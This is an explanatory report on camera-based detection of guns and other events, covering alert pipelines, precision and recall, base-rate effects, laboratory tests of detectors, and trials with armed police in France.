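# Detecting Weapons, Armed Officers and Protests by Camera: False Alarms, Misses and the Limits of Human Review

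## How camera alerts work and how their errors are counted

Automated video surveillance uses software to scan camera footage, usually live, for things that somebody wants to know about at once, such as a gun in a hand, a crowd packing too tightly or a suitcase left on a platform. Schools, railways and police forces have adopted it mostly by connecting software to cameras they already had. They have far more cameras than people to watch them. The French railway company SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of a trial France ran around the 2024 Olympic Games.

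The software sends an alert to a person, who should check the picture before anyone sends police. The system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert when no real gun is in view, and a miss is a failure to send an alert when one is. Human checking helps a great deal with false alarms but hardly at all with misses, because a miss gives the person no alert to check.

### From frame to alert

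A camera produces a stream of still pictures, or frames. Some systems send the whole stream to a server for analysis. Others, as *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021) describes, run a first check inside the camera and send only the cropped picture of the suspected gun, which saves bandwidth. Software may examine every frame or take a few per second, and under heavy load it skips some. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) presents an open-source system in which five detectors share one graphics processor. When the queue of frames waiting for a detector is full, the software discards new ones.

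Each frame that gets through goes to the detector, a neural network trained on thousands of pictures with labelled boxes around the guns. *Bridging the gap between criminology and computer vision* (Houser, McMillan and Dong, 2024) explains the steps for YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors. The network divides the picture into a grid, predicts a box around any object of interest, and attaches a confidence score to its label. The score reflects the training pictures, which may not resemble a dim corridor filmed from the ceiling, so a score of 0.7 should be checked before it is read as a 70% chance that the object is a gun.

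The vendor or the customer then picks a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Dumitru and Spînu use 0.7 for weapons. They use 0.40 for fire but 0.55 for smoke, because grey surfaces, clouds and steam are easily mistaken for smoke.

A hand, a phone and a shadow can together look like a pistol for a fifth of a second, so designers base alarms on several frames rather than one. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) counted an alarm only when the detector had marked the pistol in five successive frames. The armed-robbery system in *Distributed Intelligent Video Surveillance for Early Armed Robbery Detection* (2024) adds up the last six confidence scores and compares the sum with a threshold. If a doorframe briefly hides the gun, a single missed frame restarts the five-frame count but only slightly lowers the six-score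 sum.

Waiting for a detection to repeat over several frames can greatly reduce false alarms, though by less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent. If they were, a detector that wrongly marked one frame in a thousand would get five in a row wrong about once in a thousand million million tries. But successive frames are almost the same picture, so an umbrella that resembles a rifle in one frame will resemble it in the next. Dumitru and Spînu measured the gain for fire and smoke on 49 video clips. The detector alone raised a false alarm on 13 of the 25 harmless clips, and the full system, which waits for confirmation over several frames, did so on one. The full system caught 23 of the 24 real cases, while the detector alone caught all 24. The test was small and did not cover weapons, for which their accuracy figures come from still pictures that cannot be checked over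 several frames.

The next step keeps one incident from producing hundreds of messages. At five frames a second, a man who stands in view with a rifle for a minute produces 300 marked frames, but whoever checks the alerts needs only one. Dumitru and Spînu's software labels each alarm with its camera, event type and subject, then suppresses repeats under the same label for a set time, so a knife and a pistol on the same camera still produce separate alarms. A longer pause suppresses more repeats, but the Comité d'évaluation reports that the Paris transport operator RATP cut its pause to 30 seconds because a longer one might have hidden something important on such a busy network.

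The alert then goes to a reviewer, who accepts or dismisses it. ZeroEyes, an American company that sells gun detection together with its own remote staff, describes the task on its website. The operator sees a picture with a green box around the suspected gun, enlarges the picture, and either presses a "dispatch" button or marks a false positive. The company says looking at the enlarged picture can take under a second. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the reviewers work for the school district. They validate or cancel each alert, and validating an alert brings in the police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Principals and other staff receive the same alerts "for awareness". RATP used two stages of review during the Olympic trial. Staff in a separate room looked first and passed anything plausible to the security control room,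 which decided whether to send someone.

The French operators disagreed about whether the software should mark the event on the image for reviewers. The trial software only named the type of event. RATP would have liked a mark, but SNCF preferred that its staff interpret the image without the software's influence.

Accepted alerts trigger messages and phone calls to people on site, the emergency call centre and police. ZeroEyes says notification takes three to five seconds after verification. The company adds in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a weak Wi-Fi or mobile connection at the customer's site can cause delays.

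### Counting errors

Each decision to alert or not has four possible outcomes. If a gun is there and the system raises an alert, that is a true positive. No gun and no alert makes a true negative. A false positive, the formal name for a false alarm, is an alert with no gun behind it, and a false negative, or miss, is a gun without an alert. Two ratios summarise them:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

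recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real guns that produce an alert. Neither measure counts true negatives, the frames with no gun and no alert, because including them would make useless software look accurate. Almost every frame from a school corridor shows no gun, so software that never raised an alert would be correct on well over 99.99% of frames.

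The detector that Houser and colleagues trained to find guns in still pictures reached 94.6% precision and 85.6% recall. About one in 18 of the boxes it drew around supposed guns was wrong, and it missed about one gun in seven. They counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the labelled box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

Raising the threshold removes weak detections. Many of these are false, but some are real guns far from the camera or half hidden by a coat. Precision therefore usually rises, while recall falls or stays the same. The fall in recall can be large. Dumitru and Spînu added filters for confidence, size and colour to their fire and smoke detector and tested it on 4,306 still pictures. False alarms fell from 19.4% of the harmless pictures to 8.9%, but detection of real fire or smoke also fell, from 89.7% to 53.6%. The colour filter accounted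 for just over half of the real cases thrown out and the confidence filter for about a quarter, so a stricter threshold alone would have lost fewer of them. The researchers designed the filters to work on video together with confirmation over time, which explains the much better result on clips.

Where to set the threshold depends on who reviews the alerts. ZeroEyes says it puts detection ahead of avoiding false positives because its analysts filter those out. Some operators in the French trial instead chose strict settings to avoid disturbing their staff. A low threshold suits an organisation with plenty of reviewers, but it also gives them many false alarms, and people who see almost only false alarms tend to check less carefully.

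### Frames, events and camera-days

People who run control rooms care about incidents, but researchers have mostly scored detection by frame, and the two measures can give very different results. *Automatic Event Detection for Signal-based Surveillance* (2016) gives an example with two events of two frames each. Suppose algorithm A marks both frames of one event and neither frame of the other, while algorithm B marks one frame of each. Both score 50% by frame, but A detects only one of the two events and B detects both.

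*Scaling Video Analytics on Constrained Edge Nodes* (2019) builds that priority into its measure of recall. The software gets 90% of the credit for an event if it marks at least one frame, and the other 10% depends on the share of the event's frames it marks. A system that marks one frame of a 100-frame event scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. This weighting seems roughly right for a gun alarm, since a reviewer may need only one good picture. It is too generous to a system that sends an alert only after marking five frames in a row, because a single marked frame would not trigger an alert.

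Counting by event can also make a system look far worse. In *From Frames to Events*, Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested three published models that look for abnormal behaviour, such as fighting or falling, in the movement of people's joints. On one benchmark, all three scored above 61% by frame on the AUC-ROC, a measure on which guessing gives 50% and perfection 100%. When the researchers scored them by episode, precision was below 10%, even though the overlap between a marked stretch and a real episode had to reach only a fifth of the total time the two covered. The contrast is a little less stark than it sounds because 61% is already a poor score. The models were not looking for guns, but the same mechanism applies to gun detection. Output that flickers on and off during one incident lowers a frame score only slightly, but a reviewer would receive it as a string of separate alarms.

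Counting errors also requires a definition of "one event". Zakharova, Bouwmans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event Detection in Videos* that a slowly developing event may count as one or as several, and that "how many people entered the scene?" has two answers if somebody leaves and comes back. If a caretaker passes the same camera forty times in a shift and the system mistakes their cordless drill for a pistol each time, that counts as one false alarm or forty, depending on the definition.

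The number of false alerts per camera-day (one camera running for one day) is the useful figure for deciding how many reviewers are needed. Neither a frame score nor a precision figure gives this number.

### A base-rate example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A school district connects 1,000 cameras to software that examines five frames a second from each, or 432 million frames over the 86,400 seconds in a day. Even at one false alert for every ten million frames, the software raises about 43 false alerts a day, or nearly 15,800 a year. If one gun a year comes into view of a camera and the software has 90% recall, the district can expect 0.9 correct alerts a year, so about one alert in 17,500 is real.

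| How one counts | The same invented system |
|---|---|
| Per frame | 1 false alert in 10,000,000 frames |
| Per camera | 1 false alert every 23 days |
| Per day, all cameras | 43 false alerts |
| Per alert | 1 real gun in about 17,500 alerts |

Every row is true. A salesman would quote the top one, and a reviewer lives with the bottom two.

The share of alerts that are real depends mainly on the base rate, which is how often the target occurs in the footage. Better recall barely changes that share, since a detector that caught every gun would still give only about one real alert in 15,800. Cutting false alerts a hundredfold instead helps much more, but still only about one alert in 176 would be real.

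This problem doesn't show up in laboratory precision figures, because test sets contain many guns. Dumitru and Spînu report 94.3% precision for their weapon detector on 2,191 unseen pictures, but all except 444 of those pictures, about four in five, contained a weapon. The figure fairly describes the detector on that set, but it doesn't predict the share of correct alerts in a building where a gun appears once a year.

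Real figures of this kind are scarce. Late in 2025 The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported the findings of the state's Inspector General for Education on Baltimore County's schools, which use software from Omnilert. The software covered 9,500 cameras by the inspector's count (the district says more than 7,000) and had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023. Fewer than 1% of the alerts required a call to the police. That figure is only an upper limit, and it doesn't give the system's precision, because an alert for a real gun on a police officer's belt also requires no call.

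An alert can be technically correct but operationally irrelevant, and counting such alerts as successes or as false alarms can change the verdict on a system. SNCF's test of software for detecting abandoned objects produced 270 alerts, by the Comité d'évaluation's count. Of these, 168 were plain errors, mostly triggered by station furniture and sometimes by reflections, puddles or patches of light. The other 102 did show an unattended object, but in 81 cases it was maintenance equipment, which left 21 alerts that SNCF considered worth having. Precision is 38% if all 102 count as correct, and 8% if only those 21 do. Better training can reduce plain errors, but it does less to reduce correct but irrelevant alerts. As Houser and colleagues note, a gun detector cannot tell whether the person carrying the gun is a threat, and in many parts of the United States people may lawfully carry one in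 the open.

### The chain for a real gun

Turn now to the day when the gun is real. For the police to learn of it from the cameras, several things have to go right in a row:

chance of a timely, confirmed alert = (gun visible to an enabled camera) × (recall) × (reviewer accepts) × (message arrives in time)

If the values are 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, again invented, the product is 0.385, or about 38%. Each value seems good on its own, except perhaps the 0.5.

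The visibility figure of 0.5 covers several conditions. ZeroEyes says that its software does not detect concealed or holstered weapons and that, as a rule of thumb, the object must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame. In a common high-definition picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is about 2,070 pixels, or an area about 45 pixels square. The software must also be analysing that camera's video. During the Olympics, RATP could analyse at most 300 video streams at a time, and it switched the analysis among 830 cameras as the programme of events changed. In the invented chain, raising visibility from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the total to 62%, while perfect recall increases it only to 43%.

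Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. Recall here is counted by event and covers only guns that an enabled camera can see, so a vendor's figure from still pictures may be quite different. The steps also tend to fail together, as when bad light lowers the confidence score and gives the reviewer a murky picture to judge.

A reviewer sees only what the software has flagged, and this determines most of what human checking can do. In the invented district, a reviewer who correctly dismisses 99% of the false alerts reduces them from 43 a day to about three a week. That greatly helps everyone in the building, although even then only about one call to the police in 185 would concern a real gun. The reviewer's factor in the chain, the share of real alerts passed on, can never exceed 1. At 0.95, the reviewer wrongly dismisses one real alert in twenty. Even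 a careful reviewer cannot catch the tenth of visible guns that the detector missed, because the software never sends pictures of them.

Only someone who watches the video without being prompted by an alert can catch events the software missed. This person is a watcher, and the job differs from a reviewer's even when one employee does both in the same shift. A watcher searches hours of mostly empty footage for an event that may never come, while a reviewer judges one picture at a time, each already flagged by the software. An assurance that "a human checks every alert" covers only reviewing, so there may be no one watching the video for missed events.

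Organisations seldom know their miss rate because a miss, unlike a false alarm, leaves no record unless something later reveals it. To find misses, people have to watch video that the software did not flag, or stage events and check whether it flags them. The French committee asked for such checks and seldom got them. Watching unflagged video is impractical when the target is rare. The invented district records 24,000 hours of video a day, so if one gun is visible each year, a team would have to watch almost nine million hours, on average, to find one.

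The remaining option is to stage tests. In 2024, Houser and colleagues knew of no evaluation of gun detectors in a real-world setting. They propose starting in an area closed to the public, where people would walk past the cameras with and without guns while testers record precision and recall. Human observers could then review the same footage to see whether they or the software find more guns, and how fast. The most expensive version would add volunteer crowds and places with poor visibility. A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of recall. If a detector catches 18 of 20 staged guns, its recall on that test is 90%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The result also depends on how the testers hold the gun, since a pistol raised at arm's length in good light is easier to detect than one held low against a dark coat.

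## Laboratory tests of gun detectors

Most of the public evidence on gun detectors comes from laboratory tests. Researchers collect pictures or film a staged scene, mark every gun by hand, and compare the software's detections with those marks. Scores are often above 90%, but they depend heavily on the pictures used. One detector found four in five guns in one collection and about one in eighteen in another.

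### From edges to neural networks

In *Automated Detection of Firearms and Knives in a CCTV Image*, Grega, Matiolański and colleagues (2016) set out to build a detector with as few false alarms as possible, even if it then missed some guns, because an operator who gets too many alarms starts to ignore them. They made this choice after talking to police forces and companies that run city cameras.

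The researchers couldn't find enough real footage, so they filmed an actor indoors with a pistol, and then empty-handed or holding something harmless such as a bag or a folded umbrella. The software compared successive frames to find what had moved, traced its edges and passed small windows of the picture through a neural network. It then compared each candidate object's outline with the general shape of a pistol, and raised an alarm only if the detection lasted several frames and stayed in roughly the same place.

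The first version of the detector marked 95% of the frames in which a viewer could see the pistol. On the film without a gun, it was right about 99.3% of the time, which the researchers called unusable. That film had 7,920 frames, so the detector produced about 50 false detections in five or six minutes. The researchers then tightened the rule that a detection must last several frames until the false detections in that film disappeared, but the detector then marked only 36% of the frames with a visible pistol.

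Grega and colleagues describe the result as a near-zero rate of false alarms, but the test does not support so strong a claim. They adjusted the software until it gave no false alarms on this particular film, so the result does not show how often it would give them on other film. The film is also short, and even if its 7,920 frames were independent, finding no errors in them would be compatible with a true rate of one in 2,600, which at their frame rate is several hundred false frames a day from one camera.

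The researchers used a different method for knives, with 12,899 small image crops. Some were shot through a car window because Polish law forbids holding a knife openly in public. The software recognised 81% of the crops with a knife and wrongly flagged 5% of those without. The researchers were not very concerned about the misses because a knife in view for a few seconds appears in many frames, and the software needs to detect it in only some of them.

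Olmos, Tabik and Herrera of the University of Granada used deep neural networks in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, the source of the five-frame alarm described earlier. They first trained a network on 9,100 pictures, including guns from catalogues, tutorials and advertisements. The "gun" class also included grenades and tanks. The network recognised 32 of the 304 pistols in the test set. Training on pistols alone cut the false detections to 11, but the network still missed 206 pistols. In most of the false detections, it treated a white background as part of the pistol, because most of the training photographs had one.

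The researchers then gathered 3,000 pictures of pistols in varied settings and drew a box around each gun. The new detector found all 304 pistols in the test set. It also detected a pistol in 57 of the 304 pictures that had none.

The detector did worse on video. The team ran it on seven low-quality YouTube clips, six of them from films, including *Pulp Fiction* and a James Bond film. Counted frame by frame, it found 46% of the pistols a person could recognise, with results for individual clips ranging from 11% to 60%. It missed pistols that were dark, moving fast or in the background. The researchers then tested the alarm on 30 scenes they had picked because a viewer could see the pistol clearly, and it went off in 27. Every scene contained a pistol, so the test could not measure how often the alarm would go off without one. The reported delay of 0.2 seconds seems to refer to the video's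 running time, since the alarm needed five frames and the detector took 0.19 seconds to process each one.

### A staged attack in Seville

Film clips and catalogue photographs are poor substitutes for footage from a ceiling camera. For *Real-time gun detection in CCTV*, Salazar González, Zaccaro and colleagues (2020) used the University of Seville's security cameras to film a mock attack with handguns and rifles. Two of the cameras covered corridors and one covered an entrance with a black carpet and patches of sunlight. The researchers trained the detector on frames from the corridor cameras and tested it on footage from the entrance camera, where they had marked 1,513 guns in 1,031 frames. They also ran it on 20,260 frames from the entrance camera on an ordinary day with no weapons.

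They trained the same kind of network on 14 mixtures of pictures from three sources: the Granada collection of web images, the mock attack, and computer-generated scenes with armed figures. The table shows results for four of the mixtures at a strict confidence threshold of 0.99.

| Training pictures | Guns found, of 1,513 | False detections during the attack | False detections on the ordinary day |
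|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | 82 | 46 | 615 |
| Mock attack, corridor cameras | 293 | 53 | 492 |
| Web images and mock attack | 309 | 56 | 686 |
| Both, after computer-generated scenes | 250 | 25 | 209 |

The researchers preferred the last mixture, which had the highest average precision (AP). AP is precision averaged over every level of recall, so it summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. A detector that found every gun and drew no false boxes would score 100. The preferred model scored 41, and at the strict threshold it found one gun in six.

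The team counted guns by frame, at two frames a second, and not by event, so the result does not mean that five attackers in six would have gone unnoticed. If the team sampled the footage from the ordinary day at the same rate, that footage lasted under three hours and produced about 74 false detections an hour. Many of these may have been the same bicycle or bunch of keys detected repeatedly. Salazar González and colleagues note that security guards often silence such systems because of false alarms. They also admit that in some frames even a person would struggle to see the gun.

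### Why surveillance video is hard

Distance accounts for much of the loss in accuracy, because a gun farther from the camera covers fewer pixels. At a distance of *d* metres, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a strip 2*d* metres wide. If it records 1,920 pixels across, each metre gets 1,920 ÷ 2*d* = 960 ÷ *d* pixels. A full-size pistol is roughly 20 cm long and 14 cm high, so from the side it is about 192 ÷ *d* pixels long.

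| Distance | Pistol's length in the full frame | Area of the box around it | Length after shrinking the frame to 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 64 pixels | 2,870 pixels | 21 pixels |
| 5 m | 38 pixels | 1,030 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 10 m | 19 pixels | 260 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 20 m | 10 pixels | 65 pixels | 3 pixels |

Doubling the distance halves the gun's length in the image and cuts its area to a quarter. The last column matters because many detectors shrink each frame to 640 by 640 pixels before processing it, to save computing time. A sharper camera then helps little unless the software also processes the frame at a higher resolution or in pieces.

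With this lens, a pistol would fill 0.1% of the frame, ZeroEyes's rule-of-thumb minimum, only within about 3.5 metres of the camera. A narrower 30-degree lens extends that range to about 13 metres, but the view at that distance is only seven metres wide. The calculation assumes the pistol is seen from the side. A pistol about 3 cm thick, pointed straight at the camera from five metres, is six pixels wide.

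The Seville results were also worse for smaller guns. The preferred model's AP was 34 for guns whose boxes covered more than 96 by 96 pixels, 15 for the middle sizes and 3 for those under 32 by 32. These scores count a detection only when the software's box closely overlaps the true one, so they are lower than the 41 above, which required only a rough match.

A hand holding a pistol covers the grip and much of the frame, often leaving little more than the barrel visible, which looks like a short dark bar in a low-resolution image. In *CCTV-Gun*, Li, Yellapragada and colleagues built a test collection that makes it possible to measure how this affects detection. They combined images from the staged Seville attack and the Monash Gun Dataset, which is also staged, with images from 74 surveillance videos of real robberies and shootings. They labelled test images in which something hid the gun,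 the picture was blurred or a similar object was in view. The average handgun in the real crime footage measured 16 pixels, in video frames of 320 by 240.

All five detectors tested did worse on the 34 real crime pictures with a partly hidden handgun than on the crime footage as a whole. The detector with the best overall score fell from an average precision of 57 to 23. Three of the five did better on the hidden guns in the Seville footage, but that comparison rests on 17 pictures, too few to be reliable.

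Poor light and video compression remove further detail. In a dim corridor the camera has to collect light for longer, so a moving hand smears across several pixels, and a black pistol against a dark jacket has hardly any visible edge. Compression saves data by discarding fine detail, which at ten metres includes the gun. The five detectors lost between 5 and 19 points of AP on blurred Seville pictures.

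The part of a weapon that remains visible in the image may look much like a phone, a torch or a folded umbrella. Li and colleagues found that every detector scored 17 to 20 points lower on 29 Monash pictures with a similar object in view. People may also deliberately try to hide a weapon from the software, but none of the tests described here measured how well detectors work when they do.

### Scores on new footage

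Small and blurred guns explain only part of the poor results. In Seville, each model also did badly on the kind of picture it was not trained on. The model trained on web images scored an AP of 88 on similar images and 11 on the entrance camera. Harder footage could explain that gap, but it would not explain why the model trained on the corridor cameras scored 36 on the entrance camera and 3 on the web images, which are large, clear pictures that ought to be easy.

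This happens because training adjusts a network's internal weights until its boxes match the labelled boxes, and the network uses anything in the pictures that helps. That includes the shape of a gun, but also how large guns usually look, the camera angle and what tends to be behind the gun. The white backgrounds in Granada were an accidental cue of this kind that people could spot. Most such cues are harder to see, and nobody knows that a detector relies on them until the footage changes.

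Li and colleagues found that detectors trained partly on the real crime footage reached a handgun AP of 43 to 57 on other pictures from it, while those trained only on the two staged collections reached 4 to 12 on the same footage. The first group was tested on 185 pictures and the second on all 1,616, but the choice of pictures alone can hardly explain so large a gap. The AP for persons also fell, from between 87 and 90 to between 16 and 64.

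Training a detector on more gun pictures does not always improve its performance on crime footage. The researchers also took the detectors trained on staged scenes and trained them further on the crime footage. Four of the five did worse than versions that had started from a general collection of everyday pictures, and the fifth did equally well. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a school's corridors unless the vendor measured it on similar footage.

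### Why a balanced test set inflates precision

Even if the test pictures looked exactly like the school's video, precision would still depend on the base rate:

precision = (share with a gun × recall) ÷ (share with a gun × recall + share without × false-alarm rate)

The Granada detector flagged every test picture that showed a pistol (100% recall) and 57 of the 304 that did not (a false-alarm rate of 18.75%). Half of the test pictures showed a pistol, so its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 84%. If one picture in ten showed a pistol, the same detector's precision would be 37%. It would be 5% at one in a hundred and about 0.5% at one in a thousand.

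In real footage from Seville, the preferred model made 250 correct detections and 25 false ones during a mock attack, a precision of 91%. Adding footage from an ordinary day brought 209 more false detections and no correct ones, which lowered precision to 52%.

Researchers reasonably balance their test sets, because a set with one gun in a million frames would be useless for measuring recall. They can solve this problem by measuring the false-alarm rate separately on long, gun-free footage, as the Seville team did, but few others do this.

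### Where results stand now

Newer detectors score well on pictures like those they trained on. Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026), in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, trained a recent YOLO model on 7,959 pictures of guns, knives and blunt objects such as iron rods. On 1,588 validation pictures, it reached an AP of 92 for guns, 79 for knives and 75 for blunt objects. Its recall over all three classes was 76%, so even here it missed about one object in four. The blunt-object pictures come from 15 filmed scenes, so frames from one scene may be in both the training and validation sets, which would make that class look easier to detect than it is.

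The weapon modules in *City Sentinel* (2026), a system that combines six kinds of detection, score in the same range as earlier detectors, which reached 85% to 93% on firearm and knife pictures that their developers had assembled themselves. The experiments from 2021 and 2022 that Houser and colleagues reviewed had roughly the same results. Such scores are probably a poor measure of progress, since each team picks its own pictures. *ArmFormer* (2025), for instance, selected high-quality weapon images, many of them from a database of guns in films, and removed background clutter from them. Pictures from a school corridor would be lower in quality and more cluttered. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a general surveillance benchmark, was created because realistic surveillance pictures for such tests are often unavailable.

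*Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) describes software that first classifies a whole clip as "gun" or "no gun". One network extracts features from each sampled frame, and a second processes the frames as a sequence to classify the clip. Only clips marked "gun" go on to a YOLO detector, which draws the boxes. On staged clips, four of the nine versions they built classified all 104 test clips correctly. On a small set of real surveillance clips, half of them showing shootings, the best version reached 92% accuracy, 89% precision and 96% recall. The best existing video model they tried reached 85%.

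The test on real footage was very small. The researchers say they set aside a quarter of 100 clips for testing, although their percentages fit a test of 50 clips better. If 46 of 50 were classified correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. The 92% is also the score of the best of nine versions, the worst of which scored 66%, and choosing the best version by its test score overstates its accuracy. The test set was balanced between clips with guns and harmless clips. Those precision and recall figures imply a false alarm on about one harmless clip in eight. If a full day of a camera's footage were split into one-minute clips, and the harmless ones were as difficult as those in the test, the detector would raise more than 170 false alarms a day.

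| Footage | Who tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the same pool as the training set | Mandal and colleagues | gun AP 92 |
| Staged clips | Das and colleagues | 100% of clips right |
| Staged attack, fixed cameras | Li and colleagues | handgun AP 37–49 |
| Real crimes, trained partly on such footage | Das and colleagues | 92% of clips right |
| Real crimes, trained partly on such footage | Li and colleagues | handgun AP 43–57 |
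| Real crimes, trained only on staged scenes | Li and colleagues | handgun AP 4–12 |

The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, because deciding whether a clip contains a gun is easier than drawing a box around the gun. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested are also several years old, and a current one might do much better in the last row. Das and colleagues did not try that harder test, but trained separate versions for the staged clips and the real ones.

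### A second opinion from a vision-language model

A newer approach uses a vision-language model, which takes images and a written question and produces a written answer, to check the detector's alerts before a person does. In the design of Mandal and colleagues, when a detection is above the threshold, the software saves frames from about five seconds before, during and after it. The vision-language model processes a few key frames and drops the case if the behaviour seems harmless. Otherwise it examines the scene in more detail, writes a short report and helps to sort the threat into one of four levels, from low to critical.

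Using a second model to judge behavior could help with the false alarms that a detector handles worst, those from gun-shaped objects such as drills, since a person tightening a screw behaves differently from a person aiming a pistol. But somebody walking calmly down a corridor with a rifle may not look suspicious until it is too late, a risk the researchers do not discuss. They measured only the detector, so their results do not show how many false alarms the second model removes or how many real guns it rejects.

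Suppose a second, larger model checks each alert, rejecting 90% of false ones and keeping 95% of real ones. The invented school district in the previous section would then have about four false alerts a day instead of 43, and recall would fall from 90% to 85.5%. That would be an excellent trade for most control rooms. But like a human reviewer, the second model can't recover a gun that the detector missed. It will also tend to fail on the same pictures, because a larger model has no more detail to work with when the gun is a smudge of 16 pixels.

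*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for everyday objects rather than guns. The detector's confidence changed with the size of an object and how much of it was hidden, so no single threshold worked for all pictures. A clearly visible umbrella scored 0.61, barely over the cut-off of 0.6. In doubtful cases, the researchers gave a vision-language model the cropped region and a written description of the whole picture, and asked it whether the object was present. The paper is mainly about how the wording of a prompt can lead such models to report things that are not there, which is a concern for any system that prompts a model with "is there a gun in this picture?" thousands of times a day.

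Vision-language models are not yet an obvious replacement for specialised gun detectors. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) describes them as still worse than specialised detectors at locating objects. That judgement is a year old and these models change quickly, so a fair test would have to run current ones on surveillance footage.

### What brings errors down

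Several of the experiments suggest that the low scores on surveillance footage can be improved. Footage from the site made the largest difference in Seville. Adding frames from the corridor cameras to the web images used for training raised the AP on the entrance camera from 11 to 37 and the number of guns found from 82 to 309, although the added frames showed only other parts of the building. The test probably overstates the gain somewhat, since all three cameras filmed the same mock attack and a real attacker would bring a different gun. A school could still cheaply collect footage without guns, by saving its own false alarms, and train the detector on it.

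Training on computer-generated scenes also helped, but only when followed by training on real pictures. Models trained only on generated scenes found between two and eight of the 1,513 guns. Training on one set of generated scenes before the real pictures cut false detections on the ordinary day from 686 to 209, but the model also found 59 fewer guns.

Dumitru and Spînu trained their own weapon detector because they found no public model robust enough for surveillance. To reduce false alarms from look-alikes, they included training pictures of harmless hand-held objects without any labelled boxes. When the network draws a box on such a picture during training, the training procedure counts it as an error and adjusts the weights, so the network gradually learns what is not a weapon.

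When a gun covers only a few pixels, the pose of the person holding it can help a detector recognize it. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) proposed giving the detector the positions of a person's joints as well as the object's appearance, because people hold pistols in characteristic ways. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) gives the example of a student holding a book, which the detector mistook for a gun when it used appearance alone but not when it also used pose. The example shows that pose can correct such an error, but not how often it does, and pose presumably helps less when a desk or a crowd hides the arms.

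The use of context over time has been tested better. When Das and colleagues ran their clip classifier before the YOLO detector, the AP on staged clips rose from 81 to 86. Processing time fell by about a third because the detector no longer had to search clips without a gun. However, gun clips that the classifier wrongly rejects never reach the detector, and their weakest version lost six of 54 that way.

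Houser and colleagues argue more broadly that live video gives the software many chances to see the same gun, so a detector may miss fewer guns in practice than it does in still pictures. The Granada test supports them up to a point: the detector caught fewer than half of the pistols frame by frame but raised the alarm in 27 of 30 clear scenes. The preferred model in Seville found 16.5% of gun appearances. If frames were independent, ten of them, or five seconds of video, would give an 84% chance of at least one detection. Real frames resemble each other, so the true chance is lower. The number of detections required for an alarm matters even more. At the same 16.5%, again with independent frames, a rule requiring five detections in a row would raise the alarm in about one of every 8,000 five-frame runs. Resemblance between frames raises that figure, perhaps by a lot, but a rule strict enough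 to prevent false alarms from bicycles may also miss the gun.

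## Armed police and soldiers on camera: trials in Cannes and London

Who is holding the gun makes no difference in a laboratory test, but it matters on a guarded street, where many of the visible guns belong to police officers or soldiers. The detector identifies a gun but can't tell whether the person carrying it is allowed to, so an alert for an officer on patrol is correct but usually useless.

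Alerts for armed police and soldiers can easily outnumber all the others. Suppose soldiers guard a festival where 17 cameras run gun detection, and a patrol passes each camera ten times a day. A detector that catches every rifle and sends one alert per pass will produce 170 alerts a day. If it also sends 30 a day for tripods and umbrellas, its precision is 85%, a good score, but none of the 200 alerts needs a response. Better recall creates more work, because each soldier the detector used to miss becomes another alert to dismiss. Officers can also set off alarms during an emergency, as they did when they arrived after a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in 2025.

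### Filtering out the officers

A vendor could train the software to recognise uniforms and drop any gun alert that overlaps with one. Most of the 170 alerts would disappear, but the filter would also hide some real threats. Police move towards an attacker, so both may well be in the frame when an alert matters most. An attacker can also put on a police jacket, and an armed officer in plain clothes will still set off the alarm. If the filter wrongly drops one in ten real alerts, recall falls from 90% to 81%.

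An alert is often worth less once an officer is already there, but the officer may be facing the other way, and control room staff would still want to know that somebody behind him has drawn a gun.

The software could also compare each alert with the positions of patrols, taken from their radios, and cancel those that match. The positions would have to be accurate, since an error of twenty metres could place a patrol beside the wrong man. The French law on the 2024 trial probably ruled this out, because it forbade linking the software to other systems that hold personal data.

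The simplest choice is to keep the alerts and let the reviewer dismiss them. This works well when there are few alerts, because a person can usually tell a soldier from an intruder at a glance. At 170 alerts a day, the reviewer may start dismissing rifles out of habit.

### Officers as a test of the detector

Armed patrols also provide a supply of real guns known to be present, which gun detection otherwise lacks. If the control room knows that a patrol passed a camera 40 times in a week, and the software sent an alert on 30 of those passes, the software's recall for that kind of gun on that camera was 75%. With 40 independent passes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 86%. Passes by the same few people in the same uniforms are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the test only requires someone to count the passes and alerts.

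The French trial contains a small example, though it involves intrusion rather than guns. During the Paralympic Games, the software at Vaires-sur-Marne, a water-sports venue east of Paris, flagged two police patrols that had entered a closed area. The Comité d'évaluation asked the Paris police whether the software had missed any others. The police had not checked, but when they did, they found that only those two patrols had been there that day, so the software had detected both.

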